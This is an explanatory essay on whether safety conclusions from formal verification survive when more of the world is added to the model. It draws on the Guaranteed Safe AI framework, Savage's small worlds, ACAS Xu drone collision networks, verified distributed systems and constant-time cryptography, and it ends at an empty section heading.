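# Testing whether safety conclusions survive enlarging the modeled system

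## Safety proofs, world models and what it means to widen one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers already apply it to microchips, aircraft controllers and medical devices, and some AI researchers want to extend it to AI systems that act in the physical world. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Nobody can describe the whole world, so the description leaves most of it out. The proof holds for the description, and it carries over to the world only if nothing left out matters.

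One way to check such a proof is to add more of the world to the model, derive the conclusion again, and see whether it changes. The modellers can repeat this until the conclusion stops changing. Economists, psychologists, climate scientists and policy analysts all run tests of roughly this form on their own models. It is much less clear what a long run of unchanged conclusions implies about the things nobody has added yet.

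### The parts of a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and gave it a general definition. Under this definition, a "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification within the world model. The safety conclusion is the verifier's result, for example that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit.

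A safety proof needs a world model because harm happens outside the machine. Without one, engineers can prove things only about a system's inputs and outputs, such as that a controller never commands a valve to open faster than a set speed. To prove that nobody drowns, they need a model of how the water will move. "World model" is also commonly used for a model that gives an AI system an internal representation of its surroundings, as in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026). The world model in a safety proof is separate from the system, and people use it to judge the system.

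In the formal version of the definition, the modeller fixes a set *S* of states that the world can be in and a set *A* of actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification assigns a number φ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model *m*. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the guarantee holds if it lies in a permitted range. Because φ depends on *m*, a different world model can give a different number for the same system. The choice of *S* matters even more, because neither the safety specification nor the proof can include a quantity that *S* doesn't represent.

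### Everything relevant, but not everything

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and that where feasible it should err only toward overstating the possibilities. But they add that it "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", because the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and on where people use the system.

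These two statements would contradict each other without the word "relevant." A model of a car's brakes, for example, can omit the price of copper. But somebody has to decide which effects are relevant, and the verifier cannot check that decision because it works only on the model it receives. Proving that an omitted variable makes no difference requires a larger model that includes it. The statistician Leonard Savage met a similar difficulty in decision theory, with what he called small worlds.

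The framework offers some protection. For people and other very complex things, the modeller can specify a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to establish the safety specification for every one of them. This works well when the modeller knows which quantity is uncertain. It can also cover a cause that nobody thought of, if that cause acts through a quantity the modeller has left free. It does not cover a quantity that the modeller has fixed or never written down, and a modeller who leaves too much free will get no useful bound. Engineers can also monitor the system in use for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and hand control to a backup if they find any. The monitor can detect an omitted variable (something that affects the outcome but is not in the model) only once the variable has disturbed something the monitor measures.

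Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of modelling the world on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the safety specification to hold in every possible world, so nothing can be omitted. They think engineers might reach that level for a sensor, but they do not expect such rigour for social phenomena.

Critics doubt that the rest of the scale is good enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that reality is "not just complicated; it's also partially unknown". Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Even if they are right, the human auditors' model may not be one of the accurate ones. They add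 that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That is true of the assumptions people write down, but leaving out a variable also assumes that the variable makes no difference, and the model contains no statement of that assumption for an auditor to question.

### An allowance for error

The same paper also suggests quantifying the world model's unreliability. Suppose the safety specification covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe within the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that the model is right at all *n* steps. With one step a day for a year and ε at one in a thousand, this comes to 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent. To keep the chance of a model error over the year to at most one in a thousand, ε must be no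 more than about 2.7 in a million.

The arithmetic is sound, and Dalrymple and colleagues present it only as a very simple example, but ε is hard to know. The bound has to hold at every step, including the worst one, given that the model has been right up to then. Past performance does not provide enough evidence for such a bound. Even if ten years of daily records contain no error, and we treat each day as an independent trial, the records rule out only values of ε above about 0.8 in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is some 300 times too large for the purpose.

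Omitted variables make matters worse because the errors they cause need not be occasional. A variable can have no effect for ten years and then make the model wrong every day, and an estimate of ε from those ten years would miss it entirely. So the formula converts a belief about the model's reliability into a belief about safety, but the belief about reliability has to come from another source.

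### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million behind this line of work, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits proved safe relative to models that teams of people had audited. Those models were meant to account for "all the causal pathways" by which a deployment might cause harm, and to connect across fields, so that a lockdown in a model of an epidemic could change the demand for electricity in a model of the power grid. For the first demonstrations, though, Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle and that are hard mainly because they have many parts. That is a sensible way to start, but it selects the problems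 in which an omitted variable is least likely to cause trouble.

The programme has since dropped its machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later gave up a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

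Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes progress along two axes. Scale is how close verified products come to real deployment, and scope is what kinds of system people can formally model and verify. Increasing scope means moving from discrete to continuous states, from exact to imprecise probabilities, and from pure software to systems whose behaviour also depends on hardware, physical dynamics and learned components. Ammann lists how fast either scale or scope can increase among the open questions. The programme ends in late 2027.

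For a single proof, scope means, more narrowly, the set of variables and processes that the model represents. Ammann's kind of scope limits this one, because a formal model can include only processes that its modelling language can express.

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), deliberately limits its scope to attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. It excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels, and estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even flawless proofs would therefore leave more than half of that cost untouched. ARIA acknowledges this, and also warns that a team's threat model may omit real attack paths. Its plan gives an independent red team one week in every eight-week cycle to try to break the verified components. ARIA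 also wants teams to extend their proofs from source code down to compiled programs and processors, a practical case of widening the model, because an attacker can operate at any layer below the one the proof covers.

### Widening a world model

Widening means adding variables or processes to a model and deriving the conclusion again. In the notation above, the modeller replaces *S* with a larger set of states *S* × *Z*, where *Z* holds the possible values of the new variables. The modeller then extends *m* to describe how the new variables change and what they affect, and the verifier works out φ again. The policy and the safety specification stay the same, except that the modeller has to restate the specification for the larger set of states. A reversal is a widening after which the conclusion no longer holds. A conclusion is stable if it has held under every widening tried so far, even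 if the numbers changed, as long as they still satisfy the limit.

In an invented example, an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a town. The safety specification requires that in any year the chance of water entering an occupied home in the town stays below 1 in 1,000. The first world model represents rainfall, the river, the reservoir, the gates, and the town's homes where they stand today. The verifier proves that, in this model, the chance is at most 0.4 in 1,000.

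The engineers could test this result without widening the model. They could replace daily rainfall with hourly rainfall, which gives finer detail on a variable they already have. They could vary a parameter, for instance by assuming that the soil absorbs a fifth less water. Or they could compare the model's predictions with river readings from another decade. All of these checks are worth doing, and any of them might overturn the conclusion, but none adds to what the model represents. New data can suggest that a variable is missing if it was already having an effect when the readings were taken, but older data can't reveal a variable that starts to act only after the controller is in charge.

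The border is not always sharp. Splitting precipitation into rain and snow looks like finer detail, but snow brings in melting, a process that the first model lacked, and so it counts as a widening. Suppose the engineers begin there and carry on:

| What the world model represents | Yearly chance of flooding a home, per thousand | Below the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, river, reservoir, gates, today's homes | 0.4 | Yes |
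| The same, with snowmelt | 0.5 | Yes |
| The same, with gates that can jam | 0.55 | Yes |
| The same, with people's decisions about where to build | 3 | No |

After the third model, the engineers have some reason to relax, because the first widening added 0.1 to the figure and the second added 0.05. If each further widening added half as much as the one before, the figure would settle at 0.6, well within the limit.

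The next enlargement adds the decision to build. Before the AI system took over the gates, the meadow beside the river flooded every few years, and nobody wanted to live there. Now it floods in only about 3 years out of 1,000, so people build houses on it, and the safety specification covers those houses as well as the old ones. The water behaves just as it did in the third model. That model already implied this flood rate for the meadow, but the engineers had no reason to look at it while the meadow was empty. A monitor on the river would not have raised an alarm either, because every water level was within the range that the model predicted. Unlike the snowmelt, the building happens because the controller works so well.

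The safety conclusion survived two widenings and failed at the third. Either of the first two could have overturned it, so surviving them seems to count in its favor. But the engineers had added only water and machinery, which they knew how to model, and the reversal came from neither. It is therefore unclear whether the earlier results were evidence about the last one.

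## When a decision made in a small model stays right in a larger one

The first three models of the dam treated water on the meadow as harmless, which was true only while nobody lived there. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage asked when a person can safely treat an unsettled result like this as settled. The book set out the theory of expected utility that most economists now use. In that theory, a person whose preferences obey seven postulates chooses as if she had assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility (a number for its value) to every consequence, then picked the act with the highest average utility.

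Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure results. But the convertible will make up for its fragility only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place he hopes for, and he would regret buying either car if somebody in his family fell ill and he needed the cash. Owning the convertible is therefore itself a gamble. Savage thought the same was true of most things people call consequences when they make a decision.

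In principle Jones could escape the difficulty by using a complete description of the world, which Savage called the grand world. A person in the grand world makes only one decision, which is how to live. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, quotes Savage calling this "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, because nobody could even plan a picnic that way. Kim adds that people have no beliefs or wishes about complete descriptions of the world, since nobody can take one in. The grand world helps to state the problem, but nobody can consult it to resolve a conflict between two smaller models.

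### Small worlds and microcosms

Savage builds a small world by grouping states. In the notation used above for widening, let the grand world be *S* × *Z*, where *Z* is the set of possible values of everything the small model omits. A small-world state *s* then stands for all the pairs (*s*, *z*) with *z* in *Z*. A small-world act assigns a consequence to each small-world state, as a lottery ticket assigns a prize to each number that might come up. Each of these consequences is itself a grand-world act, because its utility still depends on *z*.

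Savage stipulates that the person ranks small-world acts exactly as she ranks the grand-world acts they represent, so the two rankings agree by definition. The problem arises when someone infers probabilities from the small-world ranking.

A small world is a *microcosm* if it obeys the seven postulates and its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. If it obeys the postulates but may fail to match, Savage calls it a *pseudo-microcosm*. He proved, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm always match. The probabilities need not. Let *g* and *h* be two consequences, with *h* better on average, and let *B* be an event in the small world. The person's small-world preferences imply this probability for *B*:

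Q(*B*) = P(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*)

P is the grand-world probability, E(*h* − *g*) is the average advantage of *h* over *g*, and E(*h* − *g* | *B*) is the average advantage when *B* occurs. Q therefore equals P only if E(*h* − *g* | *B*) = E(*h* − *g*) for every event *B* with positive probability. That is, learning what has happened in the small world must not change the average advantage of one consequence over another.

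### A trader in wheat tickets

Savage illustrated the failure with an integral over a square. An invented example with the same structure needs only arithmetic. A trader buys tickets that pay out in sacks of wheat, depending on whether there is a drought. She cares only about money and values every pound equally. A drought has an even chance, and wheat is dearer after one:

| Weather and wheat market | Grand-world probability | Price of a sack | Probability implied by her choices among wheat tickets |
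|---|---|---|---|
| Drought, weak market | 25% | £20 | 25% |
| Drought, strong market | 25% | £40 | 50% |
| No drought, weak market | 25% | £5 | 6.25% |
| No drought, strong market | 25% | £15 | 18.75% |

A sack of wheat is worth £20 on average, £30 after a drought and £10 otherwise. The small world leaves out the wheat market. Each of its states specifies the weather and where a fair spinner stops, because one of the postulates requires events with arbitrarily small probabilities. The possible consequences are no sacks, one sack and two sacks. This small world satisfies all seven postulates. The formula gives an implied probability of drought of ½ × 30/20, or 75 per cent, although the trader believes it is 50 per cent.

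Suppose one ticket pays a sack if there is a drought, and another pays two sacks if there is none. In the grand world the first is worth ½ × £30 = £15 and the second ½ × £20 = £10. An observer who assumes a 75 per cent chance of drought and a constant value of £20 per sack also gets £15 and £10. The two calculations agree on every ticket the small world can describe, so the observer could offer the trader every possible bet in wheat without finding an inconsistency or any sign that the trader's real probability of drought is not 75 per cent.

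The error matters when the observer uses the figure elsewhere. A ticket that pays £40 in cash after a drought would seem worth £30, but the trader would pay at most £20. Correcting the probability alone makes things worse. Using the true 50 per cent and the true average price of £20, the observer would value the drought ticket at £10 and the other at £20, and so choose the wrong ticket even though both inputs are correct. A risk model that multiplies one team's frequency by another team's average loss can go wrong in the same way if losses are larger in the conditions that make the accident likely.

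Adding the omitted variable does not correct the figure as long as the tickets still pay in wheat. The last column of the table includes the state of the market, but the two drought rows still add up to 75 per cent. The formula gives the same wrong total however many more variables the observer adds to the states.

Adding a new consequence reveals the error immediately. If tickets can also pay £20 in cash, the trader prefers a sack to the cash after a drought, prefers the cash otherwise, and is indifferent between them before she knows the weather. These preferences break the postulate that the ranking of consequences must not depend on which event has occurred. Similarly, snowmelt and jammed gates gave the dam engineers more states, but only the fourth model gave them a new consequence.

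### Savage's missing criterion

Savage wrote that nobody could verify his condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Given the postulates, the condition holds automatically if there are two consequences that are each worth the same in every grand-world state. But to know that a consequence has this property, a person must already know about the grand world. Cash lacks the property for Jones, because inflation affects what it is worth.

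He considered the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm "remote", but admitted that the lack of a workable criterion was "ground for caution". His reassuring example was a lottery drawn from a drum. The number drawn has no bearing on how much a car is worth to the winner, so the states of the small world are statistically independent of whatever determines the value of the prizes, and the condition holds. Similarly, if the price of wheat varied just as much but were unrelated to the weather, the implied probability of drought would be the correct 50 per cent. This suggests that an omitted variable causes this kind of error only when it changes the value of the outcomes and is also related to something already in the model.

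Savage also thought that people could enlarge almost any small world, without great difficulty, until it obeyed the postulates. Enlarging it this way makes it consistent, but the trader's small world was already consistent.

Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, took another approach by including the decision-maker's doubts about her model in the mathematics. She knows that the model may have missed something, so she distinguishes an outcome from an act that, according to the model, always leads to it. The value of the act lies between the value of the outcome and a neutral point, and a factor between 0 and 1 measures her trust in the model. If the neutral point is 10 and the factor is 0.8, an act that seems certain to yield 30 is worth 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26. The same rule makes an act that seems certain to end badly look a little better than its outcome, which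 a safety engineer would not want. The factor also measures only how much she trusts the model, not whether that trust is justified.

### Can refining the states change the choice?

Some decision theories are designed so that it doesn't matter how finely the states are divided. Causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about, has versions that do this and versions that don't. *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017) reports the philosopher James Joyce's objection that David Lewis's version does not apply to the small-world decisions people really face. Lewis called a set of states "rich" if it was detailed enough that, once the act and the state are given, learning more about how outcomes depend on acts would not change the act's value, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. This condition, like Savage's, refers to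 details that the small model omits.

The forum post *Decision theory and partition dependence* contrasts Lewis's theory with Joyce's own, which gives an act the same value however finely the states are divided. The value stays the same because an act's value in a coarse state is the average of its values in the finer states, weighted by how likely each would be if the person performed the act. For the trader, a sack is worth £30 after a drought because that is the average of £20 and £40. Dividing the drought according to the state of the market turns ½ × £30 into ¼ × £20 + ¼ × £40, which is still £15.

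This guarantee assumes that the trader has already averaged correctly over the market. Suppose instead that she had never thought about the market and guessed that a sack would fetch £12 after a drought. The drought ticket would then seem worth £6, so she would prefer the other ticket, which she correctly values at £10. When somebody mentions the market, she works out the correct figure of £30 and her choice reverses. She has broken no rule of Joyce's theory, because her opinions changed along with the states.

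In *Savage Revisited*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) doubted that people have probabilities and preferences in advance. He argued that people construct both, along with the small worlds in which they form them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. If Shafer is right, a finer analysis is a second argument rather than just a more detailed version of the coarse one, and it may favour a different choice. It is not necessarily the better argument, because the extra detail may consist of guesses.

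Savage's partial answer was to treat disagreement as a reason to think again. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that when Savage met the economist Maurice Allais in Paris, Savage learned that his own choices between gambles were inconsistent and revised them to remove the inconsistency. Someone whose coarse and fine analyses disagree can also revise them until they match, but she cannot then cite the match as evidence that the coarse analysis was right, because she made them match.

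### Binmore's case for staying in small worlds

The economist Ken Binmore thinks Savage's successors forgot that his theory includes this process of revision. A person imagines every piece of information she might later receive, asks what she would then believe, and adjusts these judgements until they are consistent. The postulates apply only after she has done this. Binmore's paper *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the method's limits with two proverbs that Savage used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them. Binmore argues that the theory has no special authority in a large world.

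He compares people who apply it everywhere with people who apply flat geometry to the whole Earth. Greek geometers who measured the angles of a local triangle would have found a sum very close to 180 degrees. On a triangle that covers much of the globe, the sum is far larger. The geometers would have learned almost nothing about this by repeating the measurement on slightly bigger fields, and widening a model in small steps may similarly fail to reveal where its conclusions stop holding.

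Binmore also proposes a way to respond to a surprise. The person refines her states to include the new possibility, but she has only her old probabilities to work with. These still bound the probability of the new event. It is at least the probability of the largest old event that guarantees the new one, and at most the probability of the smallest old event that the new one requires. For example, if an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing a white ball is between 0 and ⅔.

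The dam engineers could apply this to their third model, but only once somebody had thought of houses on the meadow. The chance that a home floods is at least 0.55 in 1,000, which is the chance that today's homes flood, and at most about 3 in 1,000, which is the chance that water reaches either today's homes or the meadow. The permitted maximum of 1 in 1,000 lies between these limits, so the engineers would know that their safety conclusion was insecure before they had modelled anybody's decision to build.

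### Agreement by arithmetic and agreement by checking

Suppose the engineers had a correct model of *S* × *Z* and derived the smaller model from it by averaging over *z* within each small-world state. Both models would then give the same overall chance of harm and the same expected utility for every act that the smaller model can describe. This agreement shows only that the engineers did the arithmetic correctly, and it covers only averages. For example, a yearly flood chance of 0.4 in 1,000 might consist of 0.1 in 1,000 in nine years out of ten and 3.1 in 1,000 in the tenth, when the snow is deep. Adding snow depth to the model would leave the overall chance at 0.4 in 1,000, but a safety specification that required less than 1 in 1,000 at every snow depth would not be met.

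Engineers seldom have the larger model before they build the smaller one. They often fix an omitted variable at one value, as the dam engineers did when they modeled homes only where they stand today. Savage's small-world states together cover the whole grand world, even if coarsely, whereas a model with only today's homes covers just part of it, and no theorem connects the result for that part to the result for the whole. In *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, Drechsler (2012) calls doubt about whether a list of states is complete "state space uncertainty" and argues that it is incompatible with Savage's small worlds.

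Savage's grand world also has a single set of probabilities, whatever act the person chooses. At the dam, the chance that people build on the meadow depends on the controller, so the engineers have to work out that chance separately for each controller. If they used the old rate of building for all of them, they would underestimate the risk most for the controllers that keep the meadow driest.

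## Proving safety again with more of the system in the model

Savage's theory offers no way to carry a result from a model of part of the world to a model of more of it, but formal verification sometimes does. In formal verification, a behaviour is a complete sequence of a system's states. The old proof still holds if the smaller model allows every behaviour of the larger model once the new variables are deleted from it. Otherwise the engineers have to prove the result again, and they may find that it is false.

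### When a proof carries over

Let *B* be the set of behaviours that the smaller model allows, and let *C* be the larger model's set with the new variables deleted. Behaviour inclusion is the condition that every member of *C* is also in *B*. If this holds, every member of *C* meets the safety specification, because the original proof showed that every member of *B* does. This assumes that the specification mentions only the old variables. The dam engineers could not have used behaviour inclusion for the houses on the meadow, because they had to restate the specification to include those houses.

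To establish inclusion, engineers often look for a refinement mapping, a rule that turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one such that the simpler model permits every resulting behaviour. In the notation for widening, the most obvious rule sends (*s*, *z*) to *s*. Abadi and Lamport (1988) proved in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* that, under reasonable assumptions, a mapping exists whenever the detailed model implements the simpler one, provided engineers can first add bookkeeping variables to the detailed model.

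A digital clock with tape over its minutes serves as the example in a short note by Lamport (1996), *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*. The small model contains only the hour, which moves from 1 to 12 and round again. From this model we can prove that the display never skips an hour. Taking off the tape adds a variable, and the clock now reads 7:58, 7:59, 8:00, 8:01. Without the minutes this is 7, 7, 8, 8. The small model allows that sequence, so the proof carries over. (Lamport's first version of the model required the hour to change at every step, which would have ruled out 7, 7. A model that people mean to widen has to allow steps in which nothing it represents changes.)

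Now suppose that somebody replaces the clock with one whose two displays change at slightly different moments, so that it can read 7:59, then 7:00, then 8:00. To describe it, Lamport adds a variable that records whether the clock is in the middle of changing the hour. A proof that each new reading is one minute later than the last would not carry over, because in the original model of hours and minutes the clock could not jump from 7:59 to 7:00. The conclusion is also false for the new clock. But the display still never skips an hour, since the hours read 7, 7, 8.

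The safety conclusion for the dam is about a probability, so the engineers have to compare the probability distributions that the two models allow. Their first model allowed only one distribution for the river's inflow. Adding snowmelt changed that distribution, so they needed a new proof. If the first model had allowed any inflow up to a limit high enough to cover snowmelt, the first proof would still have applied, but its bound would have been less favourable.

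A conclusion about secrecy can also fail even when inclusion holds. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing in the model determines which. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the program obeys the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A more detailed model might show that the program always outputs the secret bit. The first model already allowed every behaviour of the more detailed one, but the program in the more detailed model reveals the secret. Inclusion doesn't protect secrecy because it preserves only properties that can be checked on each behaviour separately, and secrecy depends on comparing behaviours with one another.

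### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect approaching aircraft and advise how to avoid them. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises left and right turns. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers then trained neural networks, which take up about three megabytes, to imitate an early version of the table.

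The system has 45 of these networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. It chooses one according to its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values). The network receives the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the speeds of both. It then selects a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

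*Reluplex* (2017) presented a method for proving properties of neural networks and used aircraft collision-avoidance networks as its case study. One property says that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network will command a turn. Such a proof covers one run of one network. The model leaves out the aircraft's motion and any later advice, so nobody can use it even to state that two aircraft will not collide.

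Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the flight dynamics and let the networks give new advice every second. They made five assumptions in the system's favour:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed and adjusts its heading once a second.
- Turns happen at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.
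- The sensors make no errors.
- The drone follows all advice exactly and immediately.

Assuming that intruders fly straight and drones respond at once would weaken a proof of safety, but it makes a collision more informative. A realistic model has to allow these behaviours along with others, so it contains every collision that the ideal model contains. In general, a counterexample carries over to any model that still allows the old behaviours, even if that model adds new ones that a proof would not cover.

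Bak and Tran searched for collisions by working backwards. They defined a collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no safe vertical separation. They divided all such states into 1,267,200 small regions by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the vertical gap was closing. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which a network would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the region was safe. If they reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, they had found a path from an ordinary start to a collision.

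This works because Bak and Tran rounded the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to a network. That leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one. Since rounding changes the system slightly, they replayed every collision path on the original networks. When a collision didn't recur there, they made the grid finer and tried again.

The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the drone was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving away from its path. The networks turned the drone back into that path and caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

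Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. With the drone's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises), all 3.7 million cases passed in about 32 minutes. This guarantee applies only to the version with rounding. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.

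Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the vertical gap was closing, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, or seven in 150 million encounters. At least 93 batches therefore had no collisions. The fastest drone in any of the seven collisions was flying at 343 feet per second.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already added flight dynamics to two simpler open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and verified both. Its HorizontalCAS analysis fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. When Bak and Tran used the same fixed speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounding, these passed too. Adding motion and repeated advice was therefore not enough to produce a collision. Collisions appeared when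 the speeds could vary. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) had analysed the same 45 networks in flight, but Bak and Tran note that such studies covered only small sets of starting positions.

The properties of single runs still hold, but it was wrong to infer from them that the aircraft would stay apart. Researchers still study the smaller problem heavily. The ACAS Xu test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) consists of the original ten properties of the networks alone. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS as its use case for certifying neural networks for aircraft.

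### Bugs at the edge of the proof

The ACAS Xu model left out the physical world, but in ordinary software the missing part can be a few hundred lines of code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a computer-checked proof that the servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. After more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers had found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

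Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in the specifications, and three were in the tools that ran the proofs. Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in two parts, because the code could only handle requests that arrived in one piece. Chapar's protocol relied on a reliable network, but the servers sent their updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a client could see the reply to a message without seeing the message itself.

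One Verdi bug was in code generated automatically from the verified part. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, its recovery made another server run out of stack memory and crash. The algorithm was correct, but the proof did not cover stack memory.

The team found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. Its developers had modeled message size, one of the variables that caused trouble in Verdi, and proved that every message would fit into a network packet. This is some evidence that widening the model helps, although the comparison involves only three systems.

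The verified parts did well compared with ordinary software. The same team read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, protocols are hard to get right, and eight months of deliberate searching found no errors in the verified protocols.

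These results suggest that engineers should first widen a model at its edge, where the verified part relies on something outside it. But where the bugs were found depends partly on where the team looked. The team excluded the operating system and the hardware, and acknowledges that its results may under-represent bugs outside the code it concentrated on.

Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the assumptions that the proofs relied on. One test delivers network messages twice or in the wrong order. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They miss the stack overflow, which came from a resource that the code used without mentioning it, because nobody had identified the assumption about that resource.

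### Timing leaks and the processor underneath

Cryptographic code can reveal a key through the time it takes to run. Programmers guard against this with constant-time programming. The standard definition, as *ProSpeCT* (2023) gives it, assumes a processor that executes instructions strictly in order and an observer who sees which instructions run and which memory addresses they use. Code is constant-time if nothing this observer sees depends on a secret. Programmers can prove that a piece of code meets this definition, and some widely used cryptographic libraries come with such proofs.

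On real processors, unlike in this model, some instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. The verified library HACL\* assumes that multiplying whole numbers always takes the same time, but Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out in *Granite* that on some processors it doesn't. A stricter model also lets the observer learn something about the numbers. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) describes this model as more realistic but harder to verify, since a proof then has to reason about the values themselves as well as what depends on what.

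The original model also omitted speculation. When a modern processor reaches a choice between two paths, it guesses which one the program will take and carries on before it knows. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in parts of the chip that affect timing. In *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2019) defined constant-time code to include the steps a processor runs after a wrong guess. Their tool for checking violations of this definition found leaks in three cryptographic libraries.

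Cauligi and colleagues let the attacker choose every guess the processor makes, instead of modelling how a particular processor guesses. A proof under their definition covers every method of guessing that doesn't itself leak secrets, because the model's behaviours already include any that such a method could produce. Engineers therefore don't need a new proof for each new chip, unless the chip makes kinds of guess that the model leaves out.

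Both models describe what happens inside the processor but leave out how long each clock cycle lasts. Many chips adjust their clock speed according to their power use, which depends partly on the data being processed. In 2022, "Hertzbleed" showed that code correctly written to be constant-time can therefore still leak secrets through timing, even to someone observing from another computer.

Engineers can widen the model before a chip exists. In *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures*, Barthe, Chuengsatiansup and colleagues (2024) tested 25 pieces of cryptographic code against 18 features that computer architects had proposed to speed up processors. One feature skips a write to memory if the value is already there. The team found that every piece of code would leak secrets if manufacturers built these features. Some of the leaks would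 exist only because of how programmers had written the code to prevent leaks under the standard model, much as the protection at the dam caused the later danger there.

Lau and colleagues take the detailed design of a simple processor, including speculation, instead of listing processor features one by one. They prove that the processor's cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on a declared list of things, such as the memory addresses a program uses. For constant-time code running on that processor, they write, this rules out leaks through "known and unknown timing side channels". The difficulty that Clarkson and Schneider described applies here. If the rules allow the processor to handle an interruption at any of several moments, a bad design could make the moment depend on a secret bit and still obey the rules. The proof therefore requires such choices to depend only on public information.

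This is a much stronger way to deal with omitted variables than adding features one at a time, because the model already includes anything in the design that affects the cycle count. However, the proof covers cycle counts and not power, so it would not cover a chip whose cycle length varies with power use. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are "only as sound as the leakage model".

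### Where verified software has held up

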